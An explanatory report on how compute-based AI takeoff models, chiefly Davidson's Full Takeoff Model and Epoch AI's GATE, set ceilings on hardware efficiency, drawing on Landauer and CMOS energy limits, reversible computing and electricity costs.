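# Hardware efficiency ceilings in compute-based models of AI takeoff

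## What the ceiling does in a takeoff model

Developers train an AI system by adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, over an enormous number of calculations, and then pay for more calculations every time someone uses it. These calculations are counted in FLOP, or floating point operations, each of which is roughly a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Compute-based models forecast what AI will be able to do from how many of these operations developers can afford. Modelers assume that some amount of computation would be enough to train a system with a given range of abilities, project how much computation money will buy in each future year, and look for the year in which developers can buy enough.

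A takeoff model is a compute-based model that estimates how long AI will take to go from doing a modest part of human work to doing all of it. If the model runs far enough into the future, it also needs a ceiling on hardware efficiency, which is the most computation that a dollar can ever buy.

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures takeoff as the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100% of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find the necessary engineering profitable and could finish it within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough chips to run AI in place of every person doing those tasks, so the measure depends on compute for both training and running AI. The 20% starting point is fairly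 arbitrary, as Davidson admits, but at 5%, a one-off success such as automated driving could count as the start of takeoff.

### The growth identity

Better algorithms get more out of the same chips. To put algorithms and chips on one scale, forecasters use effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a 2025 algorithm needs a tenth of the operations that a 2020 algorithm needed for the same result, one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten. For the largest training run at any moment, this gives an identity:

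effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add:

growth of effective compute = growth of algorithmic efficiency + growth of FLOP per dollar + growth of dollars spent

The rates here are instantaneous, so a quantity growing at rate g is e^(gt) times as large after t years. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) gives an example in which spending grows at 30% a year and the other two factors at 40% each. The total is 110% a year, so effective compute grows by a factor of a million in about 13 years.

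The ceiling limits the middle term, FLOP per dollar. If chips in the same example had already reached their limit, the total would drop to 70% a year and the same factor of a million would take almost 20 years. Progress would continue because better algorithms and bigger budgets would still add to it. A ceiling binds only if the forecast requires more hardware progress than physics allows before AI reaches the end point. Over the original 13 years, FLOP per dollar rises only about 150-fold, so a ceiling that left room for a thousandfold improvement would have no effect in this example.

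### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model (FTM) while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and published it in June 2023. The research institute Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website where anyone can change the inputs. The FTM extends Bio Anchors, an earlier model by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computation needed for transformative AI partly by analogy with brains and evolution. At each time step, the FTM calculates the effective compute in the largest training run, converts it into a share of tasks that AI can automate, and updates algorithms, chips and spending based on that share. It outputs how those quantities and world output change over time, and the dates at which AI reaches various levels of automation.

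In Davidson's model, AI must cross the "effective FLOP gap", which is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks than AI that can perform 20% of them. His best guess is four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times as much. He acknowledges that the evidence for this is thin. Comparisons between successive language models suggested about five orders of magnitude, while the correlation between brain size and IQ in humans suggested about two. He considers anything from one to eight plausible.

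Davidson's rough figure for growth from human investment alone averages half an order of magnitude a year, so four orders of magnitude take eight years. In the full simulation, frictions lengthen this to about 12 years, and having AI take over part of the work then shortens it to about five. The shortening comes from the feedback loop at the centre of the model. A larger training run produces AI that can do more tasks, including some of the research on chips and algorithms. That research then goes faster, so a dollar buys more effective compute and the next training run can be larger still. AI also raises economic output, so there are more dollars to spend.

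Davidson estimates the strength of the loop with a simplified calculation. If AI automates half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles the work done on each of those tasks. AI can also do far more of its half than people did. On Davidson's best guess about how much the human half limits total output, this multiplies output by up to another factor of four. Automating 50% of tasks therefore multiplies output by somewhere between two and eight. The calculation is for the whole economy, and he applies the same logic to research. In the model, laboratory equipment and other machinery eventually limit the speed-up in hardware research to around a hundredfold, a figure he calls a wild guess.

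That equipment bottleneck limits only how fast chips improve in a given year. It is easy to confuse with a ceiling, which limits how good they can eventually get.

Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs to reflect his uncertainty about them. Among the runs that reached full automation by 2100, the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, usually rounded to three. A tenth of these takeoffs took 0.8 years or less, and a tenth took 12.5 years or more. The median is shorter than the five-year best guess partly because the sampled gaps were smaller (3.3 orders of magnitude at the median), and partly because in some runs AI research was easier to automate than the rest of the economy. Davidson's personal median, after adjusting for things the model leaves out, was also three years.

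### GATE

The other main case is the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous (GATE) model, which Epoch AI published in March 2025. It has three connected modules. The first turns investment into effective compute, the second turns effective compute into automated tasks, and the third turns automation into economic output, part of which goes back into AI. It is meant to let economists and AI researchers explore the economic effects of automation under different assumptions. It produces paths for economic output, consumption, investment, the share of tasks automated and the split of computation between training and running AI.

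In GATE, a hypothetical planner chooses how much to consume and how much to invest in chips, research and other capital, to maximize the present value of consumption. This changes the feedback loop somewhat. AI does research work directly in the FTM, whereas in GATE the input to research is money, and AI speeds up research chiefly by making the economy richer and the investment more worthwhile. The two models still share a good deal, including the FLOP gap, which Epoch AI took from Davidson.

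Epoch AI describes GATE's outputs in its documentation as "conditional forecasts", which hold only if the assumptions do, and says they are not its own predictions. It recommends the model for the broad pattern of AI automation and considers the exact numbers much less reliable. A date or growth rate from a GATE run depends on the settings someone chose, including the hardware ceiling.

### Why research-driven progress needs a limit

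In Bio Anchors, FLOP per dollar doubles every two and a half years until it reaches a maximum. With room for five orders of magnitude of improvement, reaching it would take around four decades, so the exact maximum would hardly matter for many forecasts.

The FTM and GATE replace the trend with a law that makes progress depend on research. Before any limit comes in, the version in GATE is:

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ

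H is hardware efficiency, I is spending on hardware research, and the other symbols are constants. When φ is positive, improvements become harder to find as chips get better, but this does not account for physical limits. If research spending grows at a steady rate g, hardware efficiency eventually grows at a steady rate of λg/φ. Diminishing returns lower that rate, but H still grows without limit.

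Davidson fitted a similar law to historical data and found that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research had recently come with about 5.2 doublings of FLOP per dollar. He expects annual research spending to grow at around 17% once governments and companies realize how valuable AI is. If cumulative spending grew at that pace too, FLOP per dollar would grow at 88% a year and double roughly every nine months. Cumulative spending takes more than a decade to catch up with a jump in annual spending, so human researchers alone would not reach this rate quickly. Automating research shortens that delay. The table gives the median pace of hardware progress in Davidson's 10,000 runs as full automation approaches. Its last column shows how long five orders of magnitude of improvement would take at that pace.

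| Years before AI could automate all cognitive tasks | Doubling time of FLOP per dollar, in years (Davidson) | Years to gain five orders of magnitude at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | about 51 |
| 5 | 2.7 | about 45 |
| 2 | 1.2 | about 20 |
| 1 | 0.3 | about 5 |

The last row shows why a modeller can't leave the limit out, though it shouldn't be read as a forecast, since returns to research would keep falling. A simulation that runs for a decade past full automation could easily produce chips that do more computation per dollar and per joule than physics permits, then base its estimates of economic growth on them. Epoch AI calls the absence of ceilings a "major shortcoming" of the simple law above, and adds upper limits for both hardware and algorithms.

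Davidson was less worried about the years before full automation. His full report includes no detailed study of how long the current way of making chips can keep improving. He extrapolated the historical relationship between research and results, and made the returns to research shrink toward zero as FLOP per dollar nears its physical limit. He thought it plausible that a closer look would show his hardware forecast to be too fast, but he didn't think this was obvious, because a new kind of hardware might improve faster than the current kind. His shorter piece, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, does list the approaching limits of current hardware among the reasons takeoff might last more than five years.

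### Ceiling, headroom and the modeller's choices

The ceiling is a level of hardware efficiency, and headroom is the distance to it from the model's starting point. A model that starts at 1e18 FLOP per year per dollar and has a ceiling of 1e23, a figure chosen only for illustration, has five orders of magnitude of headroom. The starting figure is about where GATE puts present hardware. It assumes that an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, costs about $30,000 and performs around 1e15 operations per second, which comes to roughly 1e18 operations per year per dollar.

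Two modellers can agree on the efficiency ceiling and still disagree about headroom, the improvement left before hardware reaches it, because one starts from an older chip or includes the cost of the building and the power supply. Headroom also shrinks as chips improve. If efficiency doubles every two and a half years, headroom falls by a factor of ten in a little over eight years, even if estimates of the physical limit don't change.

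A modeller who adds a ceiling must choose its value. Most of the physics and much of the disagreement concern this choice, because the laws of physics limit computation per joule but don't directly limit computation per dollar. The modeller must also choose whether chips improve at full speed until they reach the ceiling or slow down long before it. Even with the same ceiling and the same starting chip, these two assumptions can give quite different hardware in the middle years, which may be when takeoff happens.

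A limit on FLOP per dollar doesn't limit the number of dollars, which can become enormous in a model where AI makes the economy grow very fast. Society could then keep buying the best possible chips without end. GATE therefore also limits the total amount of usable computation, on the grounds that computers give off heat and the Earth has a finite capacity to get rid of it. This limit holds however much anyone invests, but it applies only to physical operations, so better algorithms can still get more out of each one. How much they could add is uncertain, but Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts the likely room for software improvement at about 12 orders of magnitude of effective compute, and possibly more.

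## Estimating how much computation a joule can buy

A chip turns nearly all the electricity it draws into heat, and thermodynamics sets a minimum amount of heat for certain steps in a calculation, which limits computation per joule. Two published estimates of the maximum differ by nearly four orders of magnitude. One is about 5e15 FLOP per joule (FLOP/J) and applies to the kind of chip that companies make now. The other is about 3e19 FLOP/J and comes from a limit on any computer that erases information.

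### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information has an unavoidable cost in heat. A bit of memory can be 0 or 1. Erasing it means resetting it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states become one, and the entropy of the memory falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38e-23 joules per kelvin). Total entropy can't fall, so at least that much has to go into the surroundings. At temperature T, this takes an amount of heat equal to:

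E = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin (about 27°C), kT is 4.1e-21 joules and ln 2 is 0.69, so erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2, or 2.9e-21 joules. A joule is therefore enough for at most about 3.5e20 erasures. Forecasters use the rounder figure of 3e20.

Because the limit is proportional to temperature, a colder computer could in principle use less energy. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that works at −269°C and takes an estimated five times the minimum energy to flip. The minimum at that temperature is about 70 times lower than at room temperature. But even an ideal refrigerator would need about 70 joules of work to move each joule of heat into the room, which cancels the gain. Real refrigerators need more, and Amir notes that cooling considerably shrinks the device's claimed millionfold advantage over today's chips.

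### Converting erasures into operations

To convert erasures to FLOP/J, a forecaster has to estimate how many bits each operation erases. Forethought considers operations that take in two 8-bit numbers and output one. Each erases at least 8 bits, and the intermediate steps erase a few more. Rounding the total to 10 erasures gives 3e19 FLOP/J. Forethought estimates that current chips achieve about 1e13 FLOP/J, which leaves room for about 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement. It presents the erasure count as a ballpark figure in a rough research note.

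Ten erasures is very few for an ordinary circuit. A chip calculates a product through a long series of logic gates, most of which lose information. An AND gate, for example, turns two bits into one. An 8-bit multiplier has hundreds of gates, so the total could stay near ten only if most of the intermediate steps kept enough information to be undone, which would make the chip close to a reversible computer. The figure of 3e19 is best taken as an upper limit for a machine that erases almost nothing beyond what the operation itself requires. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) similarly calls Landauer-scale limits, when used as absolute targets, "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

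### What conventional chips could reach

Almost all present chips use CMOS, which builds logic gates from pairs of complementary transistors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient this technology could become. They assumed a digital chip that runs at ordinary temperatures, keeps memory separate from logic, and loses the energy stored in its circuits as heat whenever they switch. They deliberately made the estimate optimistic by assuming 4-bit numbers, since shorter numbers take less energy and researchers have proposed ways to train neural networks with 4-bit ones.

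A CMOS chip loses energy mainly when transistors switch, when wires charge and discharge, and when current leaks through transistors that are supposed to be off. The switching loss is:

energy per FLOP = energy per switch × number of switches per FLOP

The energy per switch has to be well above the Landauer limit for a chip to be reliable. A transistor holds its state behind an energy barrier, and thermal motion sometimes pushes it over. In the simplest model, the chance of an error is e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier. A barrier of kT ln 2 would fail half the time. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and if a tenth of them switch in each clock cycle, it makes about 1.5e19 switches a second. With a barrier of 40 kT, the chip would make around 60 errors every second, while at 100 kT it would practically never make one.

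Ho and colleagues allowed one to two orders of magnitude for reliability, compared the result with earlier estimates, and settled on a range of 3e-20 to 1e-18 joules per switch. The bottom of the range is optimistic, since it is only about 7 kT, at which the simple model predicts an error roughly once in every 1,400 switches. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the practical floor for logic that must always give the right answer at about 100 kT, or 4e-19 joules, which is within Ho and colleagues' range. The paper adds that error-tolerant work, such as running a neural network, can go below that floor.

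Ho and colleagues estimated the minimum number of switches per FLOP from a 4-bit multiplier with 16 AND gates and 12 adders. The multiplier needs 368 transistors, which they reduced to 300 because a circuit designed as a whole can often do without some of them. Typically about a tenth of transistors switch in a cycle, so the minimum is 30 switches.

Real chips also need circuits to control the arithmetic. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them are used for 16-bit operations, that is ten times what a bare 16-bit multiplier would need. The upper end of the range is therefore 3,000 switches, which assumes ten times as many transistors as a bare multiplier and no savings from idle ones. If switching is the only loss, the two ranges together give between 3.3e14 and 1.1e18 FLOP/J.

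The wires between transistors store charge, and the chip has to supply it and then throw it away. For this part of the loss:

energy per FLOP = C × L × N × V²

C is the capacitance of a metre of wire (how much charge it holds per volt), L is the average wire length, N is the number of wires charged per FLOP, and V is the supply voltage. The table lists all the model's inputs.

| Input | Range | How Ho and colleagues chose it |
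|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3e-20 to 1e-18 J | Thermal energy plus a margin for reliability |
| Switches per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | A 4-bit multiplier, with and without control circuits |
| Capacitance per metre of wire | 2e-11 to 2e-10 F | Today's value and a tenth of it |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times the spacing of future transistors |
| Wires charged per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | At least one for each switch |
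| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | Physical arguments and an industry roadmap |

The capacitance of wires per metre has hardly changed since 2007. Thinner wires have more resistance, which slows the signal, and better insulation could reduce capacitance by a factor of four at most. Wires can get shorter if transistors get smaller, but the industry roadmap expects the spacing between transistor gates to fall only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. Ho and colleagues used 38 nanometres as their pessimistic value and 2.5 nanometres as their optimistic one.

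Voltage has a large effect because it is squared in the formula. Present chips run at around 0.7 volts, and the theoretical minimum is about 0.036 volts. But at that minimum, a transistor that is on carries only about four times the current of one that is off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the energy savings. Studies of actual circuits found that the best voltage is closer to 0.2 volts, but other researchers argue that at least 0.5 volts is necessary in practice.

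The published range for wires alone is 1.5e13 to 1.3e18 FLOP/J. This seems to be a small error, since the numbers match the formula with V instead of V². Squaring the voltage gives 2.4e13 to 1.3e19 FLOP/J. The paper's discussion of leakage uses the higher figure of roughly 1e19, so the error probably didn't affect the final estimate.

A more important limitation is that the optimistic end of the estimate mostly counts energy used by the short wires inside the arithmetic unit. Reading one bit from main memory currently takes about 5 picojoules (5e-12 joules), over 30 times as much as the arithmetic for an entire 16-bit operation. A chip that often has to fetch data would stay well below the estimated limit.

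Leakage once looked like a serious problem. At the rate reported for some transistors, 80 billion of them would leak about 520 watts, most of the H100's 700-watt rating. Chipmakers have since adopted FinFETs, transistors whose gates wrap around a raised fin and shut off current much better. With leakage currents like today's and a 0.1-volt supply, 80 billion transistors would lose about a thousandth of a watt. A chip working at 1e14 FLOP per second and 1e16 FLOP/J would use ten times that on switching and wires. Ho and colleagues therefore left leakage out, though they recognise it needs better treatment at very low voltages.

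They then ran a simulation that drew each input at random from its range, with equal weight on each order of magnitude, and added the switching and wire losses. They also allowed for unknown correlations between inputs, which widened the spread. The results had a geometric mean of 4.7e15 FLOP/J for 4-bit operations and a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, which gives a one-standard-deviation range of roughly 1e15 to 2.4e16 FLOP/J.

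With every input at the midpoint of its range, switching uses about 5.2e-17 joules per FLOP and wires use about 5.5e-17, which gives 9e15 FLOP/J. The simulated mean is about half that, because the larger loss in each draw largely determines the total. Since the two losses are about equal at the midpoints, eliminating the switching loss would only about double the chip's efficiency. Most efficiency estimates that consider only transistors are therefore likely to be too high.

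For 16-bit operations, Ho and colleagues reduce the estimate to 2.9e14 FLOP/J. The H100 achieved about 1.4e12 at that precision, so they conclude there is a 50% chance that efficiency will improve by less than another factor of about 207, or 2.3 orders of magnitude. In their summary of the paper, they give the room for improvement as 50- to 1,000-fold. *GATE* later used the same estimate to set its ceiling on energy efficiency.

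### Why the two estimates are so far apart

Forethought's estimate implies 3.3e-20 joules per operation, and the CMOS estimate implies 2.1e-16, about 6,400 times as much. The difference breaks down roughly as follows, using the midpoints of the CMOS ranges.

| | Forethought | Ho and colleagues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per erasure or switch | 3.3e-21 J | 1.7e-19 J | 50 |
| Erasures or switches per FLOP | 10 | 300 | 30 |
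| Total energy as a multiple of the energy for erasures or switches alone (wires and uncertainty add the rest) | 1 | about 4 | 4 |
| Total energy per FLOP | 3.3e-20 J | 2.1e-16 J | about 6,400 |

The comparison also mixes two levels of precision, since Forethought's operations use 8-bit numbers and the CMOS estimate uses 4-bit ones. If energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits, the CMOS limit at 8 bits is about 1.2e15 FLOP/J and the gap grows from 3.8 to 4.4 orders of magnitude.

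Engineers might close parts of this gap without abandoning conventional chips. Neural networks can tolerate some errors, so chips that run them may not need the full margin for reliability. More specialised chips would use fewer transistors for control. But wires would still use energy, and a circuit that erases information at every gate can't get down to ten erasures per multiplication.

The lower estimate is thus more useful for forecasting the next decade or two of ordinary chip development. A forecaster who expects AI to invent new kinds of hardware has reason to allow for efficiency beyond that estimate, but can't tell from the Landauer limit how much of it is achievable.

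### How energy depends on precision

A figure in FLOP/J means little without the number of bits in each operation. Ho and colleagues assume that energy rises with the square of precision, so a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The assumption comes from long multiplication, where each digit of one number multiplies each digit of the other. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers this way takes 16 single-digit products, and multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes 256.

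Counting transistors gives a similar answer for the multiplier itself. The layout that takes 368 transistors at 4 bits would take about 8,000 at 16 bits, nearly 22 times as many. The comparison is more complicated for floating-point numbers, which consist of a significand (the digits) and an exponent (the position of the point). The circuit multiplies the significands but only adds the exponents. A standard 16-bit format has 11 significant bits and a common 4-bit format has 2, so the ratio would be about 30.

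The energy used by other parts of the chip grows more slowly with the length of the numbers. Moving a 16-bit number takes four times as many wires as moving a 4-bit number, and the energy for simple addition also grows roughly in proportion to length. Nvidia's specifications for the H100 list about twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, within the same power limit. Quadratic scaling would predict four times as many, which suggests that these other parts matter. This is only weak evidence about the ultimate limit, because designers chose how much of the chip to devote to each format, and a power limit isn't a measurement of the energy per operation.

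If energy rose only in proportion to precision, the CMOS limit at 16 bits would be about 1.2e15 FLOP/J, and the headroom over the H100 would be around 840-fold. With a ratio of 30, the headroom would be around 110-fold. The quadratic assumption, which gives 207-fold, is reasonable for arithmetic circuits but probably too steep for a whole chip. Replacing it would change the headroom by less than an order of magnitude.

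### Whether newer work has revised the CMOS estimate

More recent papers tend to cite the 2023 estimate without redoing the calculation, and they don't always cite it accurately. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of chips that imitate features of the brain, puts the CMOS floor at about 100 femtojoules (1e-13 joules) per operation and cites Ho and colleagues as one of its sources. Their central estimate is about 0.2 femtojoules at 4 bits and 3.4 at 16 bits. A floor of 100 femtojoules would limit chips to 1e13 FLOP/J, the figure Forethought uses for current hardware.

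Part of the disagreement may come from what people count. *Predictive first-principles simulations* sets a target of 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation for devices beyond digital CMOS, which it describes as 100 to 10,000 times below today's level for a whole system. That implies about 10 picojoules per operation today, whereas the H100's peak speed and rated power imply about 0.7. System-level figures can include memory and communication, and they reflect chips that rarely run at full speed. Ho and colleagues' CMOS limit is for an almost ideal arithmetic unit, so a complete computer would probably stop improving at a lower efficiency.

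The reliability floor of 100 kT is about twice the midpoint that Ho and colleagues used for the energy per switch. Because wires account for half the total, adopting this floor would reduce the limit by less than a factor of two. That is small compared with the uncertainty they already report, so none of this amounts to a revised central estimate.

### A limit on the size of transistors

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022) estimates a limit on the speed of a single GPU, the type of processor that most AI developers use. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. They found that the number of processing cores and the "process size", a label for each generation of manufacturing technology, explained 95% of the variation in performance. Doubling the number of cores went with about 90% more speed. Halving the process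 size with the same number of cores went with only about a third more, so smaller transistors help largely by making room for more cores.

The model assumes that transistors can't get smaller than about 0.7 nanometres, which is the width of the thinnest part of an experimental transistor from 2020 and not much more than the width of a silicon atom. The simulation puts most of the probability on limits between 0.7 and 3 nanometres, since heat or electrons tunnelling through barriers could stop miniaturization earlier. After that, designers can still fit in more cores by using fewer transistors for each, until the cores become too simple to work well. In the median forecast, transistors stop shrinking in about 2030 and chip performance stops improving in about 2033, with the fastest chips at 1e14 to 1e15 FLOP per second.

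That forecast covers 32-bit operations and excludes tensor cores, the circuits in modern GPUs that specialise in the matrix multiplications AI relies on. The H100's speed of almost 1e15 16-bit operations per second with tensor cores therefore doesn't refute it. On the measure Hobbhahn and Besiroglu used, Nvidia rates the H100 at about 6.7e13 operations per second and the RTX 5090, a graphics card from 2025, at about 1.05e14. The fastest chips have only just entered the predicted range, and it is too early to say whether they will stop there. The larger problem for AI forecasting is that the measure excludes tensor cores, which perform most of the computation in AI workloads.

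A manufacturing technology that IBM announced in June 2026 shows another weakness. IBM calls it 0.7 nanometres, the same number as the model's hard limit, but IBM's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip* explains that the label names a generation of technology and no longer matches the width of the wires in the chip. IBM fits about 100 billion transistors into an area the size of a fingernail. If that is about one square centimetre, each transistor has a space about 32 nanometres across.

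Process size was a good stand-in for physical size in the data up to 2021, but a label of 0.7 nanometres doesn't mean transistors have reached the size of atoms. IBM also increased density by stacking two layers of transistors, which is the kind of three-dimensional design that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu had explicitly excluded.

IBM estimates that an AI chip with stacked transistors could perform about 9,000 trillion operations per second, compared with about 1,500 trillion for popular chips today. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that the technology isn't ready for manufacturing and that IBM hopes to start production within five years. IBM claims a smaller gain in energy efficiency, of up to 70% over the 2-nanometre technology it announced in 2021. Stacking can keep increasing the number of transistors after they stop shrinking, but each one still uses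 energy and gives off heat. The limit on transistor size is therefore a poor substitute for a limit on FLOP/J.

### What reversible computing would change

Both energy estimates assume that computers erase information. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so the Landauer limit doesn't apply to those steps. To benefit from this, the chip must also use a method called adiabatic switching to recover the electrical energy in its circuits, which conventional chips waste.

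Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, sets out the physics. A conventional chip connects a circuit to its full supply voltage at once. Charging a capacitance C this way loses ½CV² as heat, regardless of the resistance of the path, and the stored energy goes to waste when the circuit discharges. An adiabatic chip raises the voltage gradually over a time t, which reduces the loss to:

energy lost = (RC/t) × CV²

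R is the resistance of the path, and the formula holds when t is much longer than RC. When the voltage falls, the charge flows back into the power supply. If the chip takes ten times as long over each step, it loses a tenth as much energy, and the formula gives no minimum loss.

In a real circuit, some losses stay the same at any speed, and leakage adds a loss of P × t, where P is the leakage power. Slowing down reduces the resistive loss but increases the leakage loss. The two are equal when t = CV√(R/P), and slowing down beyond that point increases the total loss.

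Thornton also explains why chips could benefit from reversible logic long before they approach the Landauer limit. A circuit can return its charge only if it undoes the calculation that put it there. If an adiabatic gate erases a bit instead, it loses the full CV², not just kT ln 2. Thornton puts the switching energy of present CMOS at about a million times the Landauer limit.

Adiabatic switching matters for the CMOS ceiling because it could reduce both switching and wire losses, which come from charging and discharging circuits. Ho and colleagues left it out of their estimate because engineers would have to redesign chips substantially to use it. It doesn't provide a new number for the ceiling, though, because the achievable efficiency would depend on the chip's speed, its leakage and the losses in its power supply.

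DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen research programmes that have made adiabatic CMOS test chips. Many worked as expected, but none has led to anything large enough to sell. He thinks the main obstacle has been the inductor, the coil that stores the recovered energy between steps. A reversible chip has to move about as much power in and out as a conventional chip would consume, so losing even a modest fraction of it in the inductor cancels much of the saving.

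He proposes solving this with superconducting inductors, which lose very little energy but need to be extremely cold. He calculates that a single layer of them would be enough for a small chip that controls a quantum computer and is already at 4 kelvin. Nvidia's B200, a high-end AI chip, would need hundreds of layers.

The most advanced attempt at reversible computing at room temperature comes from Vaire Computing, a London company founded in 2021. Kahn (2025) reported its claim, not independently verified, that early tests of components pointed to halving the electricity needed for many computations. Clarke's *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* reported that simulations had also predicted savings of 50% for the company's first complete chip. Vaire made that chip with an older 22-nanometre technology and kept the logic simple because it had few engineers.

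In Vaire's August 2025 test, its Ice River chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Michael Frank, a Vaire scientist, says it is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an energy-recycling power supply on the same chip. DeBenedictis told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" than anyone before it to a useful reversible chip. In 2026, Peddie still described the company's early chips as proofs of concept in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*.

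A saving of 30% is an efficiency gain of about 1.4 times, or 0.15 orders of magnitude. It shows that the method can work on a chip at room temperature, but it is weak evidence of whether a large AI processor could gain a factor of ten or a hundred. Designers would also need better tools, because they still lay out most adiabatic circuits by hand. Most adiabatic designs carry every signal on a pair of wires, which roughly doubles the number of transistors.

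Thornton expects reversible computing to suit repetitive calculations better than general-purpose processors, and much of the arithmetic in AI is repetitive. But if a chip runs ten times more slowly to save energy, its owner needs ten times as many chips to finish the same work in the same time. Reversible computing could therefore greatly raise the limit on computation per joule but increase computation per dollar much less.

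## Converting energy efficiency into computation per dollar

Physics limits how much computation a joule can buy, but the FTM and GATE need a limit on how much a dollar can buy. To get from joules to dollars, a modeller has to decide what electricity will cost and how long people will keep their hardware. *GATE* credits its method for doing this to Davidson:

maximum FLOP per year per dollar = FLOP per joule × joules per dollar ÷ years of use

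Multiplying the first two terms gives the number of operations that a dollar's worth of electricity can power. Dividing by the years of use gives a yearly rate, which is how GATE measures hardware efficiency. The result is a default ceiling of 1e23 FLOP per year per dollar, which users can set to any value from 1e21 to 1e25.

Only the figure for FLOP per joule comes from physics. The other two figures are guesses about the future economy, so the ceiling could be wrong by a large factor even if the physics is right.

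### The FTM's own ceiling

The hardware section of Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* doesn't give a number for the physical limit that drives the returns to research toward zero. The model's code, in Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* repository, reads its inputs from a separate spreadsheet. Inputs have a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value, which are the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of a distribution in the random runs. If the limit is one of these inputs, it varied across Davidson's 10,000 runs. Its best-guess value is unconfirmed.

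The FTM probably used a different value from GATE's. GATE relies on an estimate of FLOP per joule by Ho and colleagues, which came out in December 2023, six months after Davidson's report. Davidson may have known of the work early, though, since he thanks two of its three authors for feedback on his report.

A ceiling based on electricity prices would also fit the FTM awkwardly. When Davidson estimates how fast the supply of computation can grow, he treats "dollars spent on FLOP" and "FLOP per dollar" as roughly the number of chips in the world and the computation each chip performs. He does this because he expects production capacity to be the bottleneck once AI is very valuable, and he ignores the rise in chip prices that would follow. If FLOP per dollar stands for FLOP per chip, the natural limit is energy efficiency multiplied by the power a chip can draw, and that limit doesn't depend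 on the price of electricity.

Bio Anchors has a maximum of 1e24 FLOP per dollar in one set of its inputs. This counts all the operations a dollar buys over a chip's life, while GATE's ceiling of 1e23 FLOP per dollar covers a single year. Davidson notes that the price data in Bio Anchors assume a chip life of two years, so its maximum is equivalent to 5e23 FLOP per year per dollar, five times GATE's ceiling.

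### GATE's derivation

GATE starts with Ho and colleagues' central estimate for conventional chips, which it rounds to 5e15 FLOP/J at 4-bit precision. It then assumes electricity could fall from $0.10 per kilowatt-hour today to $0.01. At that price, a dollar buys 100 kilowatt-hours, or 3.6e8 joules. At 5e15 FLOP/J, that yields 1.8e24 FLOP per dollar, which GATE gives as approximately 1e24. Spreading that over ten years of use gives the default of 1e23.

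The table sets out these steps. Its last column repeats them with GATE's figure for 16-bit operations, a calculation that GATE itself doesn't make.

| Step | 4-bit (GATE) | 16-bit (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum FLOP per joule | 5e15 | 3e14 |
| Joules per dollar, at $0.01 per kWh | 3.6e8 | 3.6e8 |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.8e24, rounded to 1e24 | 1.1e23 |
| Years of use | 10 | 10 |
| FLOP per year per dollar | 1.8e23, or 1e23 after rounding | 1.1e22 |

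The rounding is harmless in a calculation this rough, and it allows for some costs other than electricity. At 1e23 FLOP per year per dollar, electricity would account for 56 cents of every dollar, leaving 44 cents for the chip and everything else.

### Four bits or sixteen

GATE's appendix converts the energy limit to 16-bit precision, getting about 3e14 FLOP/J, but then uses the 4-bit figure in the product without explaining why. With the 16-bit figure, the ceiling would be about 1e22 FLOP per year per dollar, roughly a tenth of the default.

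GATE bases its starting level on the H100's speed at 16 bits, but its ceiling is for 4-bit numbers. Part of the hardware improvement it allows therefore comes from using shorter numbers.

If developers learn to train and run AI with 4-bit numbers, they will get more operations from each joule, and a model that assumed 16-bit numbers would miss that gain. Counting the gain as progress is reasonable, but only if a 4-bit operation does as much for an AI system as a 16-bit one. GATE multiplies the number of operations by the efficiency of algorithms without adjusting separately for precision, so it counts a 4-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. If training with shorter numbers takes more operations to reach the same result, or can't reach it for some systems, the 4-bit ceiling is too high.

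The 16-bit result relies on Ho and colleagues' assumption that energy use grows with the square of the number of bits. If energy use grew only in proportion to the number of bits, the 16-bit ceiling would be about 4e22. The mismatch in precision therefore inflates GATE's ceiling by a factor of 4 to 16 before rounding. Modellers can make the comparison consistent by either lowering the ceiling or restating the starting level at 4 bits.

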